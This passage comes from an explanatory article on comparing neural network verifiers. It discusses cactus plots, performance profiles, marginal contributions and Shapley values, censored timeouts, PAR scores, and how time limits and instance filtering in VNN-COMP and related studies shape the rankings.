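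The success rates given earlier are points on two of these curves. Reluplex had solved 79.26% of the properties (149) after two hours, and BaBSB, Bunel and colleagues' best method, had solved 98.40% (185) after one. The number solved can't fall as time passes, so BaBSB was at least 36 properties ahead at the two-hour limit. Each property is about half a percentage point, so a few unusual properties could not account for the difference.

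On a horizontal reading of the curves, BaBSB reached Reluplex's final success rate in about a hundredth of the time. That is at most about 72 seconds, because Reluplex may have solved its last property before the two-hour limit. This factor compares the times at which the two curves reach the same height, and it need not apply to any particular property. In the six-instance example, A takes 3.6 times as long as B to reach five sixths, yet A solves three instances faster than B solves any.

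Another of their plots covers CollisionDetection, a set of 500 properties of a shallower network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Most verifiers solved all 500 within about 10 seconds, so any difference between them lies in the first few seconds. The curve for a baseline that passed the constraints directly to Gurobi stops short of 100% because some of the counterexamples Gurobi returned were incorrect, not because of timeouts. A curve that levels off below 100% can therefore mean timeouts, wrong answers or both.

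Bunel and colleagues also drew a version of the curve for 20 of the ACAS Xu properties, with the number of parts searched on the horizontal axis instead of time. The number of parts doesn't depend on the speed of the processor, so the plot is useful for comparing search strategies. But it makes methods that do a lot of work on each part, as theirs does, look better than they are.

### Performance profiles

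Dolan and Moré proposed a related curve, the performance profile, which measures each solver against the fastest one on every problem. If solver s takes time t(p, s) on problem p, its performance ratio is

r(p, s) = t(p, s) / (shortest time of any solver on p),

and its profile is

ρₛ(τ) = (number of problems with r(p, s) ≤ τ) / (number of problems).

The horizontal axis now shows a factor τ instead of a time. The curve's height at τ = 1 is the share of problems on which the solver is fastest, and its height at the flat right-hand end is the share that it solves at all. Failures get a ratio larger than that of any solved problem, so no problem has to be left out. *Best practices for comparing optimization algorithms* (2017) names this combination of speed and success rate as the main advantage of performance profiles.

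Drawing a profile requires knowing which times belong to the same instance. Suppose the times of A and B above are listed in the same order of instances, and both tools time out on the sixth. A is faster on the first three instances, where B takes 10, 6 and 5 times as long. B is faster on the next two, where A takes 2.5 and 3.6 times as long. A's profile is therefore above B's at every factor below 10, although A needs 146 seconds for its five solved instances and B needs only 82. The profile gives more weight to a tenfold difference between 1 and 10 seconds than to a 3.6-fold difference between 25 and 90. Dolan and Moré regard this as an advantage because problems that take every solver a long time no longer dominate, but it is less attractive to someone who has to wait for all the answers. If A and B had timed out on different instances, their profiles could change while their cactus plots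 stayed the same.

In Dolan and Moré's case study on optimal control and parameter estimation problems, one graph shows that LOQO was the fastest solver on about 61% of the problems, but that LOQO and MINOS each came within a factor of 4 of the best time on only about 70%. The same graph shows that SNOPT was fastest on fewer problems than either, but solved over 90% if the user could accept running times more than 40 times the best. Like cactus plots, the profiles are also fairly stable, because changing the results on one problem moves a curve by at most one divided by the number of problems.

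A weakness of performance profiles, which cactus plots don't share, is that each solver's curve depends on which other solvers are included. Gould and Scott (2016), in *A Note on Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software*, give an example with three solvers, here called P, Q and R, and five problems.

| Solver | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 | Problem 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
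| P | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Q | 1.5 | 1.2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| R | 1 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 |

With all three solvers in the comparison, Q is within a factor of 2 of the best time on two problems and R on three, so R looks better than Q at that factor. Removing P changes the best times, though Q's and R's own times stay the same. Q is now within a factor of 2 of the best time on all five problems, while R is still within it on three, and Q's profile is above R's at every factor below 4.

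Gould and Scott found the same reversal in real data from 207 least squares problems. The solver mi35 had the lowest of three curves for factors up to 5, but when they removed the leading solver, mi35 was ahead of the remaining one for factors up to 10. They recommend ranking solvers by repeatedly removing the best one and redrawing the profiles until two remain. In a cactus plot, each curve uses only that verifier's own times, so adding or removing a verifier doesn't change the other curves.

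*Benchmarking Optimization Algorithms with Quality Profiles and Test Set Profiles* (2026) lists performance profiles and data profiles among the most widely adopted tools in numerical optimization. A data profile is closer to a cactus plot than a performance profile is, because it shows the share of problems solved within a fixed budget, usually of function evaluations.

### Score-based quantile plots

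The Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP), a yearly comparison of programs that check C and Java code, adapts the cactus plot to show wrong answers. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) gives the scores: 2 points for a correct proof, 1 for a correctly reported violation, −16 for a false alarm and −32 for a wrong proof. Each run is limited to 15 minutes of processor time.

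A verifier's curve starts at a horizontal position equal to its total penalty, which is zero or negative. Each correct answer, from fastest to slowest, then extends the curve to the right by the points it earned, at a height equal to its running time. The horizontal position of the right-hand end is the verifier's final score. The time axis is logarithmic from 1 to 1,000 seconds and linear below 1 second, to fit runs that take almost no time.

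Suppose all six properties in the earlier example hold. Both tools' curves then run from 0 to 10 points. If A had reported a violation on the sixth instance instead of timing out, its curve would run from −16 to −6, but its cactus plot would be the same, because F counts only correct answers.

In 2026, UAutomizer won the overall ranking for C programs with 31,472 points. Its curve starts slightly left of zero because it gave ten wrong answers. CPAchecker came second with 27,979 points, although it solved more of the 36,402 tasks than UAutomizer did (21,632 compared with 16,550). CPAchecker's curve would therefore end higher in a plain cactus plot of the same runs.

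The order changes because the overall score doesn't weight all tasks equally. For k categories, where category i has nᵢ tasks and the verifier scored sᵢ points in it, the score is

(s₁/n₁ + … + sₖ/nₖ) × (n₁ + … + nₖ)/k.

Every category counts the same, however many tasks it contains, and SV-COMP applies the same formula to the subcategories inside each category. According to the results page of SV-COMP's *15th Competition on Software Verification* (2026), the Hardness subcategory contains 6,789 tasks, all with properties that hold. CPAchecker scored 8,628 points there and UAutomizer 664. At two points per proof, that is about 4,300 tasks against 330, which accounts for most of CPAchecker's lead in solved tasks. But Hardness is one of 14 subcategories in one of six categories, so its weight in the overall score is 1/84, or about 1.2%. In a cactus plot, where every task counts the same, its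 weight would be about 19%.

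## What do such curves leave out?

A cactus plot shows a verifier's running times but not which instance each time belongs to. It also leaves out the answers, the network sizes and the reasons some runs failed. The raw results usually contain this information, and a few extra numbers or a second plot can add it.

### Which instances each tool solves

Suppose tools C and D run on four instances with a limit of 100 seconds. C solves the first two in 5 and 50 seconds, and D solves the last two in 5 and 50 seconds. Their curves are identical, but the tools solve different instances, so someone using both can solve all four. The curves would also be identical if D had solved the same two instances as C, but then using both would solve only two.

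For two tools, a scatter plot is enough to show the difference. Each instance is a point with C's time on one axis and D's on the other, so instances that only one tool solved lie on the line marking the other tool's time limit.

For larger sets of tools, the usual reference is the virtual best solver, an imaginary tool that takes, on every instance, the shortest time that any tool in the set V took. Let s(V) be the number of instances it solves, which is the number that at least one tool solves within the limit. The marginal contribution of a tool v is

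s(V) − s(V without v),

or the number of instances that v alone solves.

The marginal contribution can undervalue tools that resemble each other. If two tools solve the same 100 instances and no other tool solves any of them, both have a marginal contribution of zero, because removing one still leaves the other. The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, avoids this problem. It adds the n tools to an empty set one at a time, in each of the n! possible orders, and averages the number of new instances that v brings:

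φᵥ = (1/n!) × the sum over all orders of [s(v and the tools before it) − s(the tools before it)].

Shapley values are easier to compute when s counts solved instances. If m tools solve an instance, the credit goes to whichever of them joins first. Each is first equally often, so each receives 1/m of the credit. The Shapley values of all the tools add up to s(V).

### Eight verifiers on 79 networks

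*Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König, Bosman and colleagues, 2024) uses these measures to compare eight complete verifiers. The study is also a chapter of König's thesis, *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (2025). It covers 79 image classifiers from public repositories, 41 for MNIST and 38 for CIFAR-10, with 100 images for each classifier, for a total of 7,900 instances. The property to verify is that the predicted class stays the same when each pixel changes by up to ε = 0.012, about 3 of the 255 steps of brightness.

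Five of the verifiers ran on a single processor core with 3 GB of memory. They were BaBSB; Marabou, the successor of Reluplex; Neurify and VeriNet, which both propagate linear expressions in the inputs; and nnenum, which propagates geometric sets of values. The other three, α,β-CROWN, BaDNB and MN-BaB, used a graphics processor (GPU). Every run had a one-hour limit and used the tool's default settings, because the study was meant to reflect the experience of a user who doesn't tune the tools.

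These are the results of the five processor-based tools on ReLU networks, with 2,500 instances for each dataset:

| Verifier | MNIST: solved | Marginal contribution | Shapley value | CIFAR-10: solved | Marginal contribution | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | 1,799 | 16 | 618 | 841 | 31 | 330 |
| nnenum | 1,754 | 18 | 600 | 76 | 8 | 28 |
| Marabou | 1,001 | 20 | 312 | 400 | 0 | 117 |
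| Neurify | 871 | 26 | 265 | 915 | 119 | 411 |
| BaBSB | 358 | 23 | 118 | 307 | 0 | 86 |
| Virtual best solver | 1,913 | | | 972 | | |

Only 42 MNIST instances and no CIFAR-10 instances were solved by all five tools. Neurify ranked fourth on MNIST by instances solved but had the largest marginal contribution. BaBSB, the best method on the five-input ACAS Xu networks, solved the fewest MNIST instances, but it was the only tool in the table to solve 23 of them.

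Among the GPU tools, α,β-CROWN solved the most MNIST instances (2,247) and had the highest Shapley value (966), but its marginal contribution was zero because at least one of BaDNB and MN-BaB also solved each of those instances. We can check the shortcut on a smaller category, MNIST networks with max-pooling (layers that pass on the largest of several values). α,β-CROWN solved 128 of these instances, including all those solved by either of the other tools. It shared 84 with both, 31 with only MN-BaB and 1 with only BaDNB, and was the only tool to solve the other 12. Its Shapley value is therefore 84/3 + 32/2 + 12 = 56, which matches König's figure.

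König concludes that the leading verifiers strongly complement each other, but within one dataset the absolute numbers support a more modest conclusion. The best CPU tool solved 94% of the instances that the virtual best solver solved on each dataset, and the best GPU tool solved 97% on MNIST and 99% on CIFAR-10. König's discussion relies mostly on relative marginal contributions, which divide each tool's marginal contribution by the sum of all the tools' contributions, so Neurify's 0.25 on MNIST represents only 26 of 2,500 instances. The differences between datasets are larger. BaDNB was the best GPU tool on CIFAR-10 and the worst on MNIST, and the best single GPU tool across both was α,β-CROWN, which solved 87% of the virtual best solver's total.

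Nobody can run a virtual best solver, because that would require knowing in advance which tool will be fastest. A realistic alternative is to divide the time between tools. König gave two tools half an hour each instead of giving one tool an hour. On MNIST, VeriNet and nnenum together solved 1,817 instances, 18 more than VeriNet alone. On CIFAR-10, Neurify and VeriNet together solved 963, 48 more than Neurify alone and close to the 972 that all five tools solved between them.

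Some of the complementarity comes from errors rather than search. BaDNB failed on 1,312 MNIST instances, always because of an error rather than a timeout. Each of the five CPU-based tools stopped with an error on at least 1,400 of the 2,500 CIFAR-10 instances, so none of their curves could have risen above 44%, however fast the search. All 746 of nnenum's failures on MNIST came from running out of memory. With 30 GB instead of 3 GB, it still failed on 667 instances, now because of timeouts. A cactus plot doesn't distinguish between these kinds of failure, so a table of failures by cause should accompany it.

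König calculated the same measures for the 2022 competition, whose entrants had adapted their tools to the benchmarks. α,β-CROWN dominated the other two GPU tools, which had marginal contributions of zero in every category. But when all tools were compared, Marabou had a larger marginal contribution than α,β-CROWN on convolutional and residual networks (36 against 15), although it solved 122 instances and α,β-CROWN solved 312. König attributes the weaker complementarity among GPU tools to the competition's smaller set of 17 image classifiers. Tuning could also explain it, since developers who know the benchmarks can remove errors that appear under default settings, but the two explanations can't be separated using these data.

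The measures also change with the difficulty of the property. At ε = 0.012, Marabou alone solved 20 MNIST instances. Over nine values of ε from 0.004 to 0.04, it alone solved 784, the most of the five processor-based tools. Its share of the marginal contributions rose steeply with ε.

### Whether the property holds

A cactus plot counts a proof and a counterexample equally, although a proof has to cover the whole region and a counterexample can end the search after one lucky guess.

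Bunel and colleagues separated their ACAS Xu results by whether the property held or was violated, and Planet solved none of the violated ones. Planet doesn't test inputs during its search, and it returns a counterexample only after it has set every ReLU to on or off. The branch-and-bound methods test random inputs in every subproblem and found most counterexamples very quickly. The pooled curve doesn't show that Planet failed on every violated property, because it also counts the properties Planet proved.

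König's CIFAR-10 results also look different after such a breakdown:

| Verifier | Solved | Of these, property holds |
|---|---|---|
| Neurify | 915 | 20 |
| VeriNet | 841 | 20 |
| Marabou | 400 | 6 |
| BaBSB | 307 | 0 |
| nnenum | 76 | 26 |

On CIFAR-10, 946 of the 972 instances that at least one of these tools solved are violated, so the curve almost entirely reflects how quickly the tools find counterexamples. nnenum is last on it by a wide margin, yet it proved the most properties, including every one that any of the other four tools proved. On MNIST, 91% of the solved instances hold. VeriNet solved the most instances there and nnenum the second most, but nnenum proved more properties (1,686, against 1,675 for VeriNet).

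Drawing one curve for proofs and another for counterexamples solves this problem. A certification authority would look mainly at the proofs, which researchers also use to calculate what share of a network's classifications are guaranteed. A developer looking for faults would care more about the counterexamples. The curves should show counts instead of percentages unless the right answer to every instance is known, because otherwise an unsolved instance could belong to either curve.

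Contradictory answers complicate the breakdown. BaBSB solved 358 MNIST instances and reported that the property holds in 161 of them, which leaves 197 reported violations. But König lists only 169 violated instances for all five tools together. That total omits at least 28 of BaBSB's reported violations, and other tools probably contradicted BaBSB on some of those.

A verifier's answer of "holds" can also mean different things. According to Ladner and colleagues, SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, estimates the range of outputs by sampling and optimization, and reports that a property holds if this range contains no violation. The true range may be wider, so the answer is strong evidence but not a proof. Another entrant, NNV, includes a statistical method that scales to larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. Such answers should be plotted on a separate curve from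 proofs.

### The size of the network

A cactus plot only ranks instances by solving time. It is easy to mistake for a graph of time against network size, especially when the number of solved instances is on the horizontal axis and the curve gets steeper towards the right. Suppose a verifier takes 1, 10 and 100 seconds on networks with two, four and six layers. Swapping the times for two and six layers would leave the plot unchanged, but we would no longer have a reason to guess that eight layers would take 1,000 seconds.

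The ACAS Xu curves can't show the effect of network size, because all 45 networks have the same number of neurons. The PCAMNIST networks do vary in size, and Bunel and colleagues plotted their results both as time against each factor and as one pooled cactus plot. The pooled plot doesn't show whether the unsolved problems were those with wide networks, many inputs or small margins.

A true size-scaling plot has network size on the horizontal axis and time on the vertical axis. To show the effect of size, it needs:

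- many sizes over a wide range, with only one dimension changing (for example, more layers of the same width);
- several separately trained networks of each size, which PCAMNIST lacks;
- the same kind of property at every size, with comparable margins;
- the median and the spread of the times at each size, together with the number of timeouts.

A timeout shows only that the true running time is longer than the limit. Suppose five networks of one size would take 500, 2,000, 10,000, 40,000 and 90,000 seconds, and the limit is 3,600. The true median is 10,000 seconds, which an accurate report would give as "more than 3,600 seconds". Leaving out the three timeouts gives a median of 1,250, and recording them as 3,600 gives a median of 3,600. Both methods make running time appear to grow more slowly with network size than it does, and the error increases with size because larger networks time out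 more often.

The median time at a given size is exact if fewer than half of the runs time out. To fit a trend across all sizes, one can use a method from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with incomplete waiting times. For example, the logarithm of the running time might be modeled as a + b × size plus normally distributed noise. The fit then chooses a and b to maximize a product with one factor per run, which is the probability density at the run's time if it finished and the probability of exceeding the limit if it timed out.

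Measurements at a few sizes still don't determine running times at larger sizes. Bunel and colleagues write that the time for linear programs grew exponentially with network size, but they give times for just two networks, the convolutional ones described earlier. If we take these times as 0.17 seconds with 1,226 ReLUs and 2 seconds with 4,804, an exponential curve fits both points, but so does a power law with time proportional to the number of ReLUs to the power 1.8. For a network with ten times as many ReLUs as the larger one, the power law predicts about two minutes per linear program, and the exponential curve predicts about half a million years.

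### The algorithm and its implementation

Researchers often want to compare algorithms, but running times also depend on the programming language, the libraries and the hardware. In the 2018 comparison, Planet and Reluplex were written in C++ and solved linear programs with GLPK, a free package. The other methods used Gurobi, a potentially faster commercial package, and the branch-and-bound methods were written in Python. The journal version reminds readers to take the difference between the packages into account.

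Counting the parts each method explores helps to separate the two. The table adds three methods to the times per part given earlier for 20 ACAS Xu properties. Its last column follows from Bunel and colleagues' figures and the two-hour limit.

| Method | Package | Seconds per part | Parts in two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planet | GLPK | 0.0015 | 4,800,000 |
| MIPplanet (mixed-integer program) | Gurobi | 0.017 | 424,000 |
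| Reluplex | GLPK | 0.30 | 24,000 |
| reluBaB (splits neurons) | Gurobi | 1.69 | 4,260 |
| BaBSB (chooses which input to split) | Gurobi | 1.81 | 3,980 |
| BaB (splits the longest side) | Gurobi | 2.11 | 3,410 |

MIPplanet and reluBaB both use Gurobi and the triangle relaxation, but their times per part differ by a factor of 100, so the package can't be the main reason for the spread in the table. The amount of work per part is a better explanation. For each part, reluBaB recomputes both bounds of every neuron, which takes about 600 linear programs for 300 ReLUs. At 1.69 seconds per part, each program takes about 3 milliseconds, not far from the 1.5 milliseconds that Planet takes for a whole part.

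The counts also help explain why reluBaB solved many more properties than Planet, although both split neurons and use the same relaxation. Planet processed parts about 1,100 times faster, so slow software can't be the reason. It must have needed far more parts, as one would expect from a method that never rebuilds its bounds. On the violated properties, its lack of a quick search for counterexamples would also have slowed it.

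The effect of the package on Reluplex is less certain. If Gurobi made solving each part ten times faster, Reluplex could explore 240,000 parts in two hours instead of 24,000. But each further level of splitting can double the number of parts, so a tenfold speed-up allows only about 3.3 more levels. The speed-up would also move Reluplex's curve left by a factor of ten, but BaBSB reached Reluplex's final success rate about a hundred times sooner than Reluplex did.

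Counts of parts also have weaknesses. Half of an input range and one state of a neuron each count as one part, though they may differ greatly in difficulty, and the trial calculations that BaBSB makes before each split aren't counted. A method that needs few parts can still be too slow. On the simpler properties of the convolutional MNIST networks, reluBaB had the tightest bounds of the neuron-splitting methods but solved none within 100 seconds. BaBSR, which has looser bounds and solves one linear program per part, did better than MIPplanet.

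The time per part also determines how much of the search an experiment tests. In an hour, BaBSR can explore about 21,000 parts on the smaller convolutional network but fewer than 1,800 on the larger one. It beat MIPplanet throughout on the larger network but lost slightly on the hardest properties of the smaller one. Bunel and colleagues suspect that BaBSR's rule for choosing splits becomes less reliable after many splits. If they are right, BaBSR may have led on the larger network partly because its searches timed out before the rule became less reliable.

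The cleanest comparison changes one component inside a single program, as Bunel and colleagues did with BaB and BaBSB, which differ only in how they choose the split. This is rarely possible with tools from separate teams. König ran the processor-based tools through a common interface, DNNV, whose version of VeriNet lagged behind the standalone one. For the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues list different solver packages for nnenum (GLPK), NeuralSAT (Gurobi) and n2v (HiGHS), and each team chose among three types of machine of equal cost. The organizers estimate every tool's startup time by running it on tiny networks, and they adjust the time limits to account for it. On a plot without such a correction, five seconds spent loading libraries would turn a 0.1-second solution into a 5.1-second one, a large shift on a logarithmic axis, but would hardly affect an hour-long run.

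### Variation between runs

One curve per tool doesn't show how much the results would change if someone repeated the experiment. Several of Bunel and colleagues' methods test random inputs in each part. If 0.1% of the inputs in a part are counterexamples and the method tries 1,000 of them, it finds one with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. In the other 37% of runs it has to keep splitting, which may take far longer. Other programs on the same machine can also change the times, even for a tool that makes no random choices. Neither the 2018 paper nor König's chapter mentions repeated runs.

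Random variation can look like complementarity. Suppose a tool has an even chance of solving each of 100 borderline instances. Two runs of the same tool would solve about 50 each and about 75 together, so each run would have a marginal contribution of about 25. The marginal contributions in König's MNIST results are between 16 and 26. Much of this complementarity is probably real, because the five tools work in very different ways, but repeated runs of each tool would show how much is due to chance.

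A good report is based on several runs of each tool, each with a different random seed (the number that starts a random-number generator). It gives the range in the number of instances solved, shows the median curve with a band around it, and lists the share of runs that solved each instance.

Repeated runs don't show how much the result depends on the choice of networks. König's 2,500 MNIST instances come from 25 networks with 100 images each, and instances on the same network are likely to be easy or hard together. VeriNet solves 45 more instances than nnenum, a lead that could come from a single network. To estimate this uncertainty, one can draw 25 networks at random from the 25, allowing repeats, recount the solved instances, and do this thousands of times to see how often VeriNet stays ahead. Drawing individual instances instead would treat the 2,500 results as independent and make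 the lead look more certain than it is.

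## How much does the time limit decide which verifier looks better?

Changing the time limit can reverse the ranking of two verifiers on the same instances and machine. Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, ran VeriNet and Oval, a branch-and-bound verifier that uses a GPU, on 929 instances of a convolutional MNIST network. With a limit of 600 seconds, VeriNet solved 868 and Oval 842. But VeriNet needed more than 10 seconds for 70 of the instances it solved, while Oval did for 19. With a limit of 10 seconds, Oval would have solved 823 and VeriNet 798, provided that both tools behaved the same way under the shorter limit.

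### Timeouts as censored measurements

A timeout gives only a lower limit on the true running time, so statisticians call it a censored measurement. Censoring affects conclusions about the networks as well as the verifiers. Ladner and colleagues list a CIFAR-10 classifier for which α,β-CROWN proved 60.28% of the test images robust and timed out on another 14.33%, so the true share of robust images could be between 60.28% and 74.61%.

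An average over solved instances leaves out timeouts, so it can make a tool that solves fewer instances look faster. On the smaller of two fully connected MNIST networks, Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN solved 868 of 960 instances in 31.44 GPU-hours, while VeriNet solved 580 in 66.65. If every unsolved run lasted the full 600 seconds, timeouts account for 15.3 of α,β-CROWN's hours and 63.3 of VeriNet's. The solved runs then took about 67 seconds on average for α,β-CROWN and 21 for VeriNet. VeriNet looks about three times as fast, but the two averages cover different instances, and α,β-CROWN's includes at least 288 that VeriNet did not solve.

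The usual remedy is the penalised average runtime, or PAR, which counts each timeout as a fixed multiple k of the time limit T. For N instances, of which u are unsolved,

PAR-k = (sum of the solved times + k × T × u) / N.

PAR-2 counts a timeout as twice the time limit, and PAR-10 counts it as ten times the limit. Lower scores are better. The table shows both scores for tools A and B from the six-instance example, under three time limits.

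| Limit (seconds) | Solved by A | Solved by B | PAR-2, A | PAR-2, B | PAR-10, A | PAR-10, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 11.0 | 18.3 | 51.0 | 85.0 |
| 22 | 3 | 4 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 111.0 | 82.8 |
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 57.7 | 47.0 | 191.0 | 180.3 |

With a time limit of 100 seconds, A's PAR-2 is (146 + 200)/6 = 57.7 and B's is (82 + 200)/6 = 47.0, so B has the better score. A has the better score with a limit of 10 seconds. The order changes at 25 seconds, when B solves its fifth instance.

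The ranking also depends on the multiple, k. With a 22-second limit, B solves four instances and A solves three, but A solves its three very quickly. A has a slightly better PAR-2 score, and B has a much better PAR-10 score. As k grows, the score depends more on the number of solved instances. If k is greater than N, the number of instances, the tool that solves more always has the better score, however slow it is.

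A PAR score is not an estimate of the true average. The five networks in the previous section had true times of 500 to 90,000 seconds, with an average of 28,500. With a limit of 3,600 seconds, their PAR-2 score is 4,820 and their PAR-10 score is 22,100. We also can't compare PAR scores from experiments with different limits. If we raised the limit for A and B from 100 to 1,000 seconds and they solved nothing more, A's PAR-2 score would rise from 57.7 to 357.7 and B's from 47.0 to 347.0, even though neither tool got worse.

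### What a longer limit adds

In the worst case, each further unstable neuron doubles the work of branch and bound. Raising the limit from T₁ to T₂ then lets the verifier handle

log₂(T₂/T₁)

more neurons. Going from 100 seconds to two hours multiplies the time by 72, which is enough for about six more. Twenty more neurons would need a limit about a million times as long, so 100 seconds would become more than three years.

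This calculation assumes that the verifier never discards a part early and that every part takes the same time. Real searches depart from it in several ways:

- If good bounds limit the growth to a factor of 1.2 per neuron, the same 72-fold increase is enough for about 23 neurons.
- Some verifiers split the input region instead. With the five inputs of ACAS Xu, halving every range once produces 32 times as many parts, so 72 times as much time allows little more than one further round of halving.
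- A GPU processes parts in batches. Until a batch is full, extra parts add little time. Later batches can also take longer than early ones, as Kaulen and colleagues suspect happens in Oval.
- A lucky guess can produce a counterexample at any point, whatever the number of unstable neurons.
- A verifier that runs out of memory gains nothing from more time.

A verifier may also divide up its time based on the limit. On the fully connected MNIST networks, α,β-CROWN spent up to the first 40% of its time budget, or 240 seconds, on a mixed-integer programming step. With the same setting and a shorter limit, it would move on to the next step sooner. The competition gives each tool the time limit along with the network and the property, so any entrant can do this. Cutting off a cactus plot at 100 seconds therefore doesn't always show what a tool would have solved with a 100-second limit.

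Even where the doubling assumption holds, it describes how much deeper the search can go, not how many more instances the verifier will solve. That number depends on how many instances need slightly more time than the current limit. Kaulen and colleagues ran three verifiers on 500 instances of a CIFAR-10 network from the Marabou benchmark. Each verifier solved only 11 to 15 instances between 10 and 600 seconds, at most 3% of the set. The verifiers solved most of the others very quickly or not at all, and they would have ranked the same with a limit of 10 seconds as with 600. On the convolutional network at the start of this section, the same sixty-fold increase in time added 70 instances for VeriNet but only one for α,β-CROWN.

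### The limits in use

Published comparisons use very different time limits. The last column of the table gives the number of doublings from 20 seconds to each limit, which is also the number of extra neurons the limit allows under the worst-case assumption.

| Comparison | Limit (seconds) | Doublings from 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| safeNLP, VNN-COMP 2026 | 20 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, VNN-COMP 2026 | 100 | 2.3 |
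| ACAS Xu, VNN-COMP 2026 | 116 | 2.5 |
| Kaulen and colleagues, 2025 | 600 | 4.9 |
| Research on certified training | 1,000 | 5.6 |
| Bunel and colleagues, 2018 | 7,200 | 8.5 |

(The safeNLP networks classify sentences, such as questions about whether a chatbot is human. Certified training means training a network so that a verifier can prove it robust.)

Time limits are comparable only within one study or between studies that use similar hardware, because faster machines do more computation in the same time. Bunel and colleagues used a single processor core, while most entrants in the 2026 competition used a GPU. Three of those entrants solved all 186 of the competition's ACAS Xu instances within 116 seconds each. Bunel and colleagues' best method had not reached that success rate after an hour per property.

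In the competition, whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which may differ between instances, but the rules cap their total at six hours. Ladner and colleagues give the examples of six instances with an hour each and 100 instances with 3.6 minutes each. Six hours divided equally among the 186 ACAS Xu instances is 116.1 seconds each, which explains the odd limit of 116 seconds. The safeNLP team drew 1,080 specifications at random, whose 20-second limits add up to exactly six hours. In TLLVerifyBench, a script instead uses the chosen limit to determine how many networks to include. The organizers don't seem to enforce the cap strictly, since their list gives 15.0 hours for one benchmark and 11.5 for another.

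The cap limits how much the organizers pay for cloud machines. The time limits of all the 2026 benchmarks add up to 147.5 hours, so 13 tools that entered every benchmark and always timed out would need about 1,900 machine-hours. But the cap forces a choice between long limits and many instances. Short limits favour tools like A, which answer easy instances at once, over tools that take longer to compute tight bounds but then need fewer parts. Long limits leave room for only a few instances, so chance affects the result more. With six instances, a single one changes the result by 17 percentage points.

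Many of the proposers also develop verifiers, so they could choose time limits that suit their own tool. Seven other tools scored higher than the CORA team's verifier on the CORA benchmark in 2026, so the benchmark's short limits did not help that verifier much, if at all.

According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the time limit has mattered more since 2025, when the competition stopped giving extra points for speed. An answer after one second now earns as many points as one just before the limit.

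Short limits also make the correction for start-up time important. In 2026 the start-up times the organizers measured on tiny networks ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 for ACT, an open-source verifier from the University of New South Wales. Without the correction, nnenum would have had 19.1 seconds to work on each safeNLP problem and ACT only 9.1. ACT's start-up time would be only 0.15% of a two-hour limit.

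The correction is measured on a tiny network that loads almost instantly, so it leaves out the time a tool needs to load or compile the largest network in the competition, which has 138 million parameters. Whether a comparison should correct for start-up at all depends on how many properties the user checks. Anyone checking a single property has to wait for the tool to start, but with thousands to check, a user may be able to start it once and keep it running.

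### Selecting instances by difficulty

A time limit separates two tools only on instances that one solves in time and the other does not. Benchmark designers therefore often remove easy instances, such as the CIFAR-100 images that plain CROWN could verify. The α,β-CROWN team kept some images with known adversarial examples, about 18% of the instances, to catch verifiers that wrongly report a proof.

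Such filtering makes the differences between tools look larger. Suppose a benchmark has 60 easy and 40 hard instances. Two tools both solve all the easy ones, but the first solves 10 of the hard ones and the second solves 20. On the full set, they solve 70% and 80%. With the easy instances removed, they solve 25% and 50%, so the second tool looks twice as good as the first. Both pairs of figures are accurate, but a user who wants to know how often each tool will succeed on ordinary images needs the unfiltered ones.

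It is harder to say which tools the filtering favours. Removing the easy images hurts tools that rely on quick, loose bounds. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic 2026 entrant that tries CROWN and then an optimized version of it, proved none of the remaining CIFAR-100 properties. But α,β-CROWN also loses images it could have proved, because it can prove every image that plain CROWN can. If a verifier with a different kind of bound failed on some of those images, the filter has removed instances on which α,β-CROWN would have been ahead. Measuring the net effect would require running all the tools on the removed images.

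For the vision transformer benchmark, the same team removed the images that a CROWN-like method could easily verify and those for which a strong attack, with 1,000 restarts of 100 steps each, found an adversarial example. The remaining instances mostly test difficult proofs, so a tool that is good at finding counterexamples gets little credit. The team warns that the benchmark may also fail to expose unsound verifiers, since few of its instances have a counterexample that such a verifier could wrongly rule out.

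Other designers adjust the property instead of discarding images. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the Oval21 benchmark uses a binary search to find, for each image, a perturbation size ε at which both adversarial attacks and incomplete verification methods fail. A complete verifier therefore has to search on every instance. This makes the benchmark useful for comparing search methods, but one can learn little about the network from the share of solved instances, because the property differs from image to image and depends on what the simpler methods could solve.

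Kaulen chose the instances in the Challenging Certified Training benchmark based directly on the running times of one verifier, α,β-CROWN. He ran it with a limit of 1,000 seconds on 10,000 test images for each of six networks. For each network, he then sampled two instances that took up to 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds and three that timed out. The stated aim was to cover a broad range of difficulty and to include instances that a leading verifier could not solve.

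Timeouts make up 30% of the resulting 60 instances but only 5% of the original 60,000, so the instances on which α,β-CROWN is weak are overrepresented. Suppose another verifier also timed out on 5% of the full set, but on instances unrelated to α,β-CROWN's timeouts. With the same limit, it would time out on about three of the 60 instances and α,β-CROWN on 18, although the two solve the same share of the full set. A slower verifier with similar methods would get no such advantage, because it would fail on the same 18 instances and probably on others. Despite this bias, α,β-CROWN solved more of the benchmark than any other entrant in 2026. Selecting instances according to the running times of several tools, or weighting each group by its share of the full set, could reduce the bias.

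### Stopping runs that will probably time out

Timeouts take up most of the computing time in many experiments. On the Marabou benchmark, α,β-CROWN used 51.7 GPU-hours, about 51 of them on the 307 unsolved instances. Kaulen and colleagues tried to save this time by predicting, during a run, whether the verifier would finish before the limit.

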